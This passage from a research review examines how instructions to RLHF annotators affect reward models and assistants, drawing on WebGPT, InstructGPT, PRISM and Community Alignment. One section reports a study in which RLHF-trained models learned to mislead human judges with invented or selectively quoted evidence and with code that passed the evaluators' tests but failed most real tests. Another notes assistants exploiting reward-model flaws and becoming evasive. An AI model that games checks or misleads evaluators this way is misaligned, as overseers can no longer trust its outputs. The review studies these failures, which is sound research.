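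Comparisons took about 10 minutes on average, and the project collected about 21,500 of them, or roughly 3,600 hours of work. Most annotators had at least an undergraduate degree, and all had passed a paid trial lasting a few hours. Even so, for most of the project OpenAI required every step in only a tenth of the comparisons and just the final verdict in the rest. OpenAI trained the reward model only on that verdict, because Nakano and colleagues found that also training it to predict some of the other ratings did not significantly improve its accuracy.

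Annotators agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging whether references support an answer improves agreement because the procedure is less ambiguous. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure agreement on the same answers without references, so these figures are not a test of it. The 73% rate is also close to the rate for InstructGPT's annotators, who followed a different procedure on different prompts.

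The method's main weakness is that a source can support a false claim. When asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish will bring success, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers present this as an example of the model relying on an unreliable source. To prevent such answers, annotators rated how trustworthy sources were, but OpenAI had to decide what makes a source trustworthy, and the researchers did not expect everyone to agree with those decisions.

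Nakano and colleagues also warned that the procedure rewards a model for choosing references that annotators will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the overall evidence. An annotator who reads only the quotations in an answer cannot see what the model left out. As one remedy, they suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

OpenAI hired new annotators, who had not seen the detailed guidelines, to compare WebGPT's answers with the most popular answers on Reddit. It removed WebGPT's references and gave the annotators much shorter instructions. In these, it still told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious, and warned them that answers might contain subtle errors or made-up information.

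These annotators preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. Under the detailed procedure, other annotators preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over answers that people had written with the same browsing tool. WebGPT was compared with different answers in the two cases, so the gap does not measure the effect of the instructions. The researchers considered the second result more meaningful, partly because checking an answer that has no references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

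### Wrong answers that survive a check

Training a model with RLHF can also make its errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with known correct answers to measure how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot responses and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

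| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers people approved | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

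The models' actual correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. In the second case, people ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In the reading task, people earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and they used the full three minutes whether the answers came from the model before or after RLHF. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs from the model after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

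People had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. Each passage contained everything needed to answer the question, and the dataset's creators had established the correct answers by having several people work without a time limit. With only three minutes, people could do little more than look for the evidence that the model cited. After RLHF, that evidence was more convincing, even when the model had invented it or quoted the passage selectively.

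Taking a majority vote among more annotators would not have helped. If each person independently accepts a wrong answer 65.1% of the time, the majority of three will accept it about 72% of the time. Voting makes the more common judgment even more common, so it increases errors when more than half of the annotators are fooled.

The programming task shows how a model can learn to pass the particular checks people make. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a person wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's full set. The original model's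 program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet it often failed the first test people tried. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so people depended more on their tests.

When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the problem. Giving annotators more time might not have fixed that reward, because one of the two reward models for the reading task had learned from people who were told to do their best without a time limit.

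The models had 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024, and people judged whether single answers were correct instead of comparing two. The study still illustrates a risk of asking annotators to verify answers. Training a model on their verdicts reduces the errors that their usual checks catch, leaving the ones those checks miss.

### What annotators wrote about their choices

For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA told annotators to search the internet when they were unsure whether a response was correct. Correctness ranked second in the guidelines, after following the user's instructions and ahead of formatting and clarity. Annotators were to prefer the response that challenged a question's false premise, or the one that expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer. HelpSteer3-Preference later allowed similar fact-checking.

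Wang and colleagues then examined annotators' written reasons for their preferences. They took one justification for each of 6,618 pairs and had a language model identify which of 24 qualities the annotator mentioned, using a list from Sharma and colleagues. Annotators mentioned qualities related to the dataset's own attributes, such as correctness and coherence, in 90.1% of cases. They mentioned style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness, in only 5.9%, and agreement with the user's views or a match with the user's writing style in 1.4%. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their advice to focus on substance had worked.

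The reasons people give for a choice are not always what caused it. Annotators who find a false answer more believable because it sounds confident will sincerely write that it is more accurate, since they may not know that its tone persuaded them. The guidelines had also told annotators which reasons counted, and they had just scored each response for correctness and coherence, so those words were fresh in their minds.

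There was also no comparison group of similar annotators who had not received the advice, so nobody can tell how often annotators would have mentioned style without it. Sharma and colleagues had used a different method to find the influence of style and agreement in Anthropic's data. They estimated how well each quality predicted the annotators' choices, and a quality can predict choices even if annotators never mention it.

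The 90.1% also covers more than factual content. Wang and colleagues counted "well written" as related to helpfulness, and the classifier found it in 38.0% of justifications, but found truthfulness in only 16.0%. Annotators discussed correctness or completeness more generally in 61.4%, but a remark that a response left something out doesn't show that the annotator checked its facts.

Researchers could test the advice directly by changing the tone of a response without changing its claims, then showing both versions to annotators who had received the advice and annotators who had not. If the advice works, tone should affect the first group's choices less, whatever reasons they write down.

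### When an instruction to verify can work

Annotators can verify some claims but not others. Anyone can open a link or search for the number of US electors. In a similar example from NVIDIA's guidelines, two responses each give a wrong time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and an annotator who looks it up should reject both. For claims like these, a developer can ask annotators to check, pay them for the extra minute, and include hidden test questions with dead links or false numbers to see whether they do.

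Other claims take longer to check than most projects allow. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed about 90 minutes to judge three research reports in detail, partly because they checked citations. Annotators told to verify such a report in ten minutes could at best spot-check it. The developer could instead assign a few claims to each annotator and combine the results.

With a fixed budget, spending more on careful checking leaves less for collecting extra opinions. Three quick judgements of 3 minutes each take about as long as one 10-minute comparison of the kind used for WebGPT. Suppose a checked judgement is right 80% of the time and the errors in quick judgements are independent. If each quick judgement is right 60% of the time, the majority of three is right about 65% of the time, so the careful check is better. If each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time,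 so three quick judgements are better. In practice, people tend to be misled by the same confident wording, so their errors are not independent and extra votes improve accuracy less than in this calculation. It therefore makes sense to spend the time checking factual claims that sound plausible, and to rely on quick judgements for tone and clarity.

Annotators who cannot understand what they find need more than time and a search engine. Someone without medical training may find a paper that appears to support a dose and not realise that it concerns a different group of patients. Prompts on such technical subjects need specialists, although the physicians in the HealthBench study also often disagreed with each other.

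Annotators also need a way to report that they could not check something. Both Lambert and NVIDIA let annotators skip tasks they could not judge, but this removes the hardest questions from the data, so the reward model learns little about them. A separate "could not verify" label would keep those comparisons available for a specialist and prevent guesses from entering the training data as if they had been checked.

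## Whose point of view annotators are asked to take

Two accurate responses can suit different people. An annotator asked which is better could choose the one they like, the one the user would like, the one most people would choose, or the one that fits the developer's policy. Many guidelines don't specify which standard to use, and the same annotator could honestly choose differently depending on the standard.

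### One essay, four verdicts

Suppose a user asks for a persuasive essay arguing that nobody under 30 should be allowed to vote. The annotator is 24 and finds the idea offensive. The model has produced four responses:

- A is a forceful, one-sided essay.
- B is the same essay with a closing note that it presents only one side.
- C is a balanced overview of the arguments for and against.
- D politely declines to argue for taking away people's right to vote.

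| Question | Possible answer | Who could correct the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | D, because the annotator dislikes the cause | Nobody |
| Which would this user prefer? | A, because the user asked for it | The user |
| Which would most people prefer? | C, if most people like to see both sides | A representative sample of the public |
| Which best fits the developer's policy? | B, if the policy allows one-sided essays but requires a label | Whoever wrote the policy |

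For most prompts the four answers coincide, since nearly everyone prefers code that runs. They come apart over taste, refusals and contested subjects.

If the guidelines don't specify a question, annotators will pick their own. Suppose 60% of them answer for the user and choose A over D, while 40% answer for themselves and choose D. Two annotators will agree only 52% of the time, and the fitted reward for A will exceed D's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. That gap reflects how many annotators read the question each way.

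### Guessing what the user meant

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Sometimes the prompt stated the task, but it might instead contain two stories about frogs, and the annotator had to work out that the user wanted a third. This instruction helps with the essay about voting because annotators who follow it set aside their dislike of the cause.

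But the annotators were not the users, as the researchers acknowledged, and the two groups probably had little in common. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. Annotators also couldn't see where a response would appear.

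Even "the user" can mean more than one person. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who builds a product on the model and wants people to spend as much time as possible using it, though those people may not want that themselves.

The rules for close calls in the final evaluation introduced other points of view. Annotators chose the response they would rather receive, which put them in the user's position but let them keep their own tastes. They ranked flawed responses by likely harm, which made them think about the people the task would affect most. For the essay, those might be the voters under 30.

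### Three reasons to count an annotator's judgement

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, each with its own reason for counting their judgement.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators judge as the system's designers would if they had time to look at every case. The designers can overrule them freely, because the aim is to reproduce the designers' views. Annotators can also provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes, which gives designers who disagree with them a reason to reconsider. In a third role, annotators have authority, like members of a small legislature. Their choices count because they represent the people affected, and they can settle a dispute that has no correct answer.

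| Role | Whom to select | Example of wording | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' reference labels, or agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Is this harmful given what you know?" | Agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
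| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would the community find this offensive?" | Neither reference labels nor agreement | The share of people who hold each view |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither reference labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

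A developer cannot give annotators an independent say while dismissing those who disagree with it. But Coyne allows designers to extend their judgement through people who know more than they do. If designers want to avoid what a community finds offensive, they should hire people who understand that community, even if those people often disagree with them.

### Applying the roles to real projects

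Coyne classifies InstructGPT mainly as extension, partly because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But Coyne finds two inconsistencies:

- OpenAI also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which suggests that it wanted knowledge the researchers lacked.
- The instructions told annotators to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without specifying whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Coyne suspects that vague instructions like this partly explain why annotators often disagree.

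The first criticism seems too harsh, because Coyne's own exception covers it. Researchers who want to avoid insulting groups they know little about can reasonably hire people who know more. The second criticism is plausible but untested. Coyne did not measure how annotators understood their instructions and calls for research on the question.

The three roles are more useful for identifying a check that OpenAI missed. OpenAI could have asked some customers to rank the responses to their own prompts and compared their rankings with the annotators'. If the goal was to give users what they intended, the users themselves were the best reference. Screening annotators against researchers' labels could show that both groups made the same guesses about what users intended, but not that those guesses were right.

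Authority is the most controversial role. One objection is that annotators cannot have independent authority over a company that hires them, writes their questions and decides what to do with the answers. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and leave them to make decisions, and that a developer could do the same.

In a consultation that it described in August 2025, OpenAI collected the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared them with its Model Spec. It adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and rejected others "based on principle or feasibility". In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence, because OpenAI kept the final say. Coyne warns that a company which presents such a consultation as a public decision can appear to pass on responsibility that it still holds.

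Another difficulty is deciding which subjects a representative group should control. Coyne would let such a group decide whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, even though the result is a matter of fact. A majority could then vote to withhold a true answer. Coyne accepts that the group's discretion may need limits, but does not say what limits would apply here.

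### Asking people what they prefer

Lambert's minimal instructions asked annotators which response they "personally" found more useful. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) put the same kind of question to a much more varied group. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to chatbots and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made a reply good. They asked each person to hold two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening message.

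No model suited most people. In the US sample, the most popular one had an average chance of 45% of being a participant's favourite out of four, compared with 25% for a random pick. The ranking of models also depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among African participants. Some of these shifts may be noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings of the top ten.

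Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. The model chosen by 100 men from the US sample tended to suit other people less well than the model chosen by 100 people from the whole sample. When annotators give their personal judgements, the choice of whom to hire can therefore influence the results as much as guidelines do when annotators judge by a policy.

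Personal preference can also conflict with a developer's policy. Participants gave lower scores to responses with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and lower scores still to refusals, though a company might require such responses on abortion or elections.

PRISM is less useful for isolating differences in taste, because participants chose their own topics. The researchers did find groups of people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within these groups, but members of a group usually saw replies from different sets of models, and the same person can rate an identical reply very differently on two occasions.

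### A larger set of personal choices

A newer dataset, Community Alignment, avoids part of this problem because many people judged the same prompts and responses. Meta collected its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). At least ten people compared the responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

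The instructions told annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion", ignoring what the company or anyone else might value, and to avoid the influence of news articles and "other sources of information". Annotators who took this literally could not have looked up facts, so the dataset is a poor guide to which of two confident answers is true.

Meta removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed its checks, but it did not screen for agreement. In one check, only one of four responses was relevant to the prompt, such as an essay shown alongside a recipe, a joke and help booking a cruise. In another, reviewers judged how well annotators had explained their choices. Coyne advises against reference labels when collecting opinions, but a test with one relevant response catches people who aren't reading without penalising unusual tastes.

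Meta tried to recruit a group representative of the people who use generative AI in each country, but fell well short. It ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. All the task instructions were in English, so even this subset excludes people who don't read it.

Personal choices also depend on which responses people are shown. A grieving person might want a response that draws on their faith, but cannot choose one if all the responses are secular. To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and tested 21 language models on the same prompts. People's preferences varied widely within each country, while the models' English responses nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. On average, a set of four responses from a model included one with traditional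 values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses with diverse values, this rose to 60%.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that the models' English responses match only 41% of people's preferences. People may be less dissatisfied than that figure suggests, because it leaves out every case in which someone chose a standard response from Meta's Llama model. US participants did so 61% of the time, and Indian participants 35%.

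### Predicting what someone else prefers

Developers can't always ask the user, so they may ask annotators to judge on the user's behalf. Dong, Hu and Collier tested how well people do this in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024). They gave crowdworkers profiles of real respondents to US opinion surveys and asked which of two answers each respondent had given.

Three crowdworkers made a prediction for each of 300 questions. The majority was right on 190 of them (63.3%), compared with 50% for guessing. If their errors were independent, each crowdworker was right only about 59% of the time. They did somewhat better when they were confident (30 of 42 right), but that sample is too small to show that their confidence was reliable.

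Even 63.3% may overstate how well the crowdworkers understood the individual. If 63% of the public gives a certain answer, anyone who always predicts that answer will be right 63% of the time without reading a profile. Dong and colleagues do not report how accurate the crowdworkers would have been without the profiles, or how often the crowdworkers' own opinions would have matched the person's.

These were survey questions, and the answers to them may be harder or easier to predict than preferences between chatbot responses. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4 predict which responses PRISM participants had preferred. It was right about 73% of the time, whether it had each person's full profile or only the least informative item in it, so it was probably predicting which response people in general would like. The profile mattered more on the survey questions, where GPT-4's accuracy fell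 from 63% with the full profile to 59% with only the least informative item.

Simple descriptions of a user may therefore do little to help an annotator judge as that user would. Nationality could be especially uninformative. In Meta's survey, people within a country differed greatly in the values they wanted from everyday responses, but the researchers did not find similarly large differences between countries.

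Some researchers give annotators a rule for guessing preferences that a profile doesn't cover. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), annotators chose the response that a particular famous person would prefer. The instructions told them to assume that people like responses that support their views, and not to "overthink" whether the person might want to hear the other side. This makes the task easier and probably increases agreement, but an assistant trained on such labels would learn to tell people what they already believe. That would be a problem for a public assistant, though it may not matter in a study of how well models infer preferences.

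Other projects ask annotators only how well a response fits a particular person or community. Annotators for *CommunityBench* (2026) read a profile of a Reddit community and chose the response closer to its opinions and style. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators judged which answer to a programming question better suited a described person, and were told explicitly that correctness was not the criterion. This separates fit from correctness, but someone else then has to check that the code works.

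The most direct way to measure the guesswork is to have both the user and an outsider judge the same conversation. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) describes a small project of this kind. People rated their own conversations with a chatbot, and three outsiders then assessed fewer than 100 of those conversations as if they had been the users. The project focused on whether the chatbot's style resembled the user's. A developer could use the same design for comparisons by having users choose between two responses to their own prompts and then asking annotators to predict the choices.

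### Does the point of view change the labels?

An experiment to answer this would randomly assign annotators to the four questions and give them all the same responses. Röttger and colleagues ran a similar experiment on labeling hate speech, and annotators who gave their personal feelings agreed with each other about as often as those who applied a short definition. Changing "you" to "the user" in a question might also have little effect unless annotators learn something about the user.

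For assistant responses, the best available evidence comes from comparing separate datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured whether people preferred responses that agreed more with the user. They describe Anthropic's annotators as playing the role of a user, while voters on the public website Chatbot Arena were real users and Community Alignment's annotators gave personal opinions. A language model scored how much each response agreed with the user's claims. The last column leaves out pairs with equal scores.

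| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less | Agreed more, when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

With ties removed, Anthropic's annotators and Chatbot Arena's real users favoured agreement equally often, so playing a user made no visible difference on this measure. Community Alignment's annotators hardly favoured it at all. The gap between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment was wider when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

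This suggests that annotators asked for their personal opinions don't necessarily reward flattery. This may be because many of Community Alignment's prompts were written in advance, so the flattery was often aimed at someone other than the annotator. But the datasets also had different prompts, responses and annotators, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test the effect of the wording separately. They suggest that the three ways of collecting data may have led people to take on different roles.

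### Choosing a point of view

Asking annotators for their personal judgement is the most direct option, because they know what they like. The results depend on who the annotators are, so a developer that uses this option should spend more on recruitment than on guidelines. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that individual annotators need not be balanced, because balance can come from combining people with clear and different standpoints. The developer has to combine their judgements carefully. If 70% of people prefer one kind of response on every contested subject, a majority vote in a large group will favour it every time, and the labels will not reflect the preferences of the other 30%.

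Taking the user's point of view is closest to what a helpful assistant has to do, but it is the hardest to do well when annotators can't ask the user. Developers can reduce the guesswork by having the people who wrote the prompts choose between the responses, or by telling annotators the purpose of a request.

Judging by policy is the easiest to check, since two annotators who disagree can look up the rule. But an annotator who thinks the rule is wrong will produce the same label as one who supports it, so the developer won't learn about the objection from the labels. Asking annotators for their reasons can help. For *CoVal*, a dataset OpenAI released in January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) paired people's rankings of responses to contested prompts with explicit criteria that reflected the values behind the rankings. Scores based on these criteria also predicted rankings the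 researchers had not used to develop the criteria.

Coyne recommends using different roles for different qualities. The company could decide on an assistant's tone, a community could provide evidence about what is offensive, and people with medical knowledge could judge whether a dose is correct. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open what to do when the qualities conflict, and that a developer would again have to choose between extension, evidence and authority to settle it.

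The essay about voting could go through two stages. First, people trained on the policy would check whether the assistant may write it and whether it needs a label. Then users who had asked for persuasive essays would choose between several versions that followed the policy. The 24-year-old annotator could work in the first stage without liking the essay, and could record an objection to the policy separately.

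## How instructions carry over into reward models and assistants

A rule in the guidelines can change what an assistant writes only by first changing annotators' choices and, through them, the reward model. The effect can fade or grow at each step.

### From a rule to a reward gap

Take the two one-sentence answers about why the sky is blue: the accurate one about scattered light and the fluent one about the sea. Suppose annotators choose the accurate sentence with probability 0.8. The developer then tells them to look up any explanation they are unsure about, and the probability rises to 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds:

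$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$$

The new rule halves the share of wrong choices and adds 0.81 to the gap. Raising the share of correct choices from 0.5 to 0.6 would add only 0.41, so an increase of ten percentage points widens the gap more when annotators already strongly favor one response.

The next step is training the assistant. If training perfectly balances reward against β times the penalty for diverging from the starting model, the result has a known form:

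$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(D)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(D)} \times e^{(r_A - r_D)/\beta}$$

Here A is the accurate sentence, D is the one about the sea, and π(A)/π(D) is how many times as often the trained assistant writes A as D. If the starting model writes both equally often, and no other answers, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that annotators choose the accurate answer | Reward gap | Accurate answers after training, β = 1 | Accurate answers after training, β = 0.2 |
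|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.20 | 45% | 27% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 90% | 99.998% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the assistant's responses match the proportions in which annotators chose them. A lower β shifts the assistant towards the majority's choice. At a β of 0.2, a rule that raises annotators' rate of correct choices from 0.8 to 0.9 makes almost no difference to the assistant, while a rule that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the assistant from mostly wrong to mostly right.

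The larger gap may barely matter for one prompt but decide the outcome for another, where accuracy competes with something else annotators like. Suppose the false answer is also longer, and annotators choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 83% of the time, a reward difference of 1.59. If the two rewards simply add up, the accurate answer scores 0.20 lower than the false one under the old guidelines and 0.61 higher under the new ones. With β at 0.2, the accurate answer's share rises from 27% to about 96%.

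In practice, training stops well before the assistant reaches the optimum this formula describes. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 and thought the penalty probably had very little influence during most of the training. At that weight, an assistant at the optimum would write almost nothing but the highest-scoring response. Because training stops earlier, its length affects the assistant's responses more than β does.

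Reward models seem to turn labels into rewards much as the formula assumes, at least for familiar kinds of response. Bai and colleagues checked whether a reward model that gave one reply an 80% chance of winning was right about 80% of the time. The predictions of the model trained only on helpfulness data matched annotators' choices very closely, while the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

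### What optimisation magnifies

The calculation does not distinguish features that the guidelines mention, such as accuracy, from others that they may not, such as length. If annotators consistently favour a feature, for any reason, the reward model can learn it and training can then exaggerate it. This is how Anthropic's assistants became evasive and how the convincing wrong answers that Wen and colleagues studied arose.

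When people's choices tend to favor longer answers, a reward model trained on those choices can score well by learning to prefer length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested how well people's comparisons identified outputs written to a higher standard. By one estimate, which depends on an assumption about how length affects choices, about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Length and quality often go together, so this does not mean that people chose by length alone.

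The unwritten preferences also vary between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits annotators' choices favoured in several collections. Votes from chatbot arenas, where people compare anonymous models, did not appear to favour polite responses, although the other datasets did. The arena votes also showed little or no preference for less harmful responses. The instructions may have had little effect on these differences, because the people and prompts differed too, and the researchers attribute some other differences between the datasets to subject matter.

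Bai and colleagues checked whether their assistants were exploiting flaws in the reward model by training separate reward models on two halves of their comparisons. They then trained an assistant to score highly on one reward model and scored its responses with both. The two scores agreed until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. From then on, the assistant was partly learning peculiarities of one half of the data. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

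This check can't detect a flaw that both halves share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If annotators throughout the project favour web links that they never open, both reward models will score those links highly, and their scores will still agree. The check would also miss a mistaken rule in the guidelines. Finding it would take people who had not followed the rule.

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the trained assistant's responses, which lets annotators mark down traits that training has exaggerated. Bai and colleagues tested this approach in a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons of replies by an early model. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among replies from the early model, from a system that picked the best of several replies, and from assistants already trained with RLHF. Annotators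 clearly preferred the second assistant.

The researchers did not change the definition of "helpful" for the later comparisons, so the effect of an instruction depends partly on the responses being compared. The better replies were also harder to rank. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of annotators' choices between the early replies, but only 67% of their choices between replies from RLHF assistants.

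### Teaching people how to judge

One randomised experiment tested how teaching people to make comparisons affected the behaviour of a system trained on them, but it used sequential decision tasks, not text. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people compared short paths of a vehicle that earned and lost points as it crossed a grid. The researchers taught one group of ten people to judge each path by the points it earned, and another to judge it by the quality of the decisions. A control group of ten learned neither method.

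Both lessons moved people's choices towards the method taught. The researchers then fitted a reward function to each group's choices and worked out how a vehicle would behave if it maximised that reward. Choices from the group taught about decisions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's choices did, while choices from the group taught about points led to it less often. The researchers attribute the second result to the difficulty of working out the underlying rewards from choices based on points. People can follow an instruction and still make choices that are harder to learn from.

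Changing only the question, for example from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path reflects better decision-making?", had smaller effects. With nine or ten people in each group, most of the shifts could have been due to chance.

Annotators' beliefs about a system can also affect how they compare its outputs. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared videos of a simulated self-driving car, and their beliefs about the car's capabilities significantly changed their preferences. A sentence in the guidelines about what a model can do may therefore influence the labels, even if it gives no rule for judging responses.

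### Same tweets, different screens

The strongest evidence from text comes from a study of Twitter posts. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) collected new labels for 3,000 tweets and tested whether the design of the labeling task affected models trained on those labels. They randomly assigned 917 US annotators to five versions of the task, which differed only in the arrangement and order of the questions. All the annotators read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, with examples, and could reopen the definitions at any time.

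For each version, three people labeled every tweet. The researchers then trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each version, repeating the training ten times. They tested the trained models on tweets left out of training, using labels from all five versions. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, so guessing would score 50%.

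| Arrangement of the questions | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech | Model's accuracy, offensive | Model's accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
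| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The share of items labeled as hate speech was a quarter higher in the version with the most than in the version with the least, although the definition was the same in both. Annotators applied both labels least often when the two questions appeared on the same screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that developers use this version most, because it takes the fewest clicks.

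The models differed less than the labels. Accuracy varied by 3 points for offensive language and just over 2 for hate speech. Agreement between versions on each tweet's majority label for hate speech (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, while agreement between the models' predictions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. Training seems to have averaged out much of the disagreement.

Some of that disagreement would have existed anyway, because different people labeled the tweets for each version. Kern and colleagues did not run the same version with two separate groups, so their study doesn't show how much two models can differ by chance. Models also did no better on labels from their own version than on labels from the others, as they probably would have if the models had learned a different standard from each version.

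The experiment shows that a detail of the task can affect a trained model even when the written definitions stay the same. It doesn't show how much changing the definitions would matter, and BERT classified single tweets rather than learning which of two responses people prefer.

### Changing how people judge responses

Two other studies from 2023 trained reward models on judgements of model responses, but varied the task format instead of the guidelines. *Peering Through Preferences* compared separate ratings with direct rankings. For human annotators, the preference implied by the ratings disagreed with the ranking in 58% of comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychology experiments from 1971 that found such reversals, in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher rating.

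The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings. They used each to pick the best of several responses from the same language model, then compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model. Whether evaluators ranked or rated the responses, the results favoured the reward model trained on that kind of feedback. The format had therefore affected which responses the reward model selected, as well as the labels. A developer who tests an assistant in the same format used to train it may overestimate how much people will like it.

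*RLHF and IIA* (2023) found a more drastic effect, though GPT-4 made the choices in place of human annotators. Each set mixed responses from GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. The reward model learned to score GPT-4's responses higher when each set contained two responses, but GPT-3.5's higher when each set contained four.

The title refers to the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the assumption that adding another option does not change the relative odds of the existing ones. This assumption can fail. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a good answer to a bad one. A model that scores answers by their log-odds will score the good answer 0.85 higher. If annotators instead pick the best of four answers, the bad one and three nearly identical good ones, the bad answer still gets 30% of the votes, but the good ones split the remaining 70% and get about 23% each. The same model will then score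 the bad answer 0.25 higher than each good one.

In this example, asking for a full ranking and splitting it into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would avoid the problem because each good answer would still beat the bad one 70% of the time. A small change in the instructions, from "rank them all" to "pick the best", could therefore reverse what the reward model learns.

### Reward models trained for one goal

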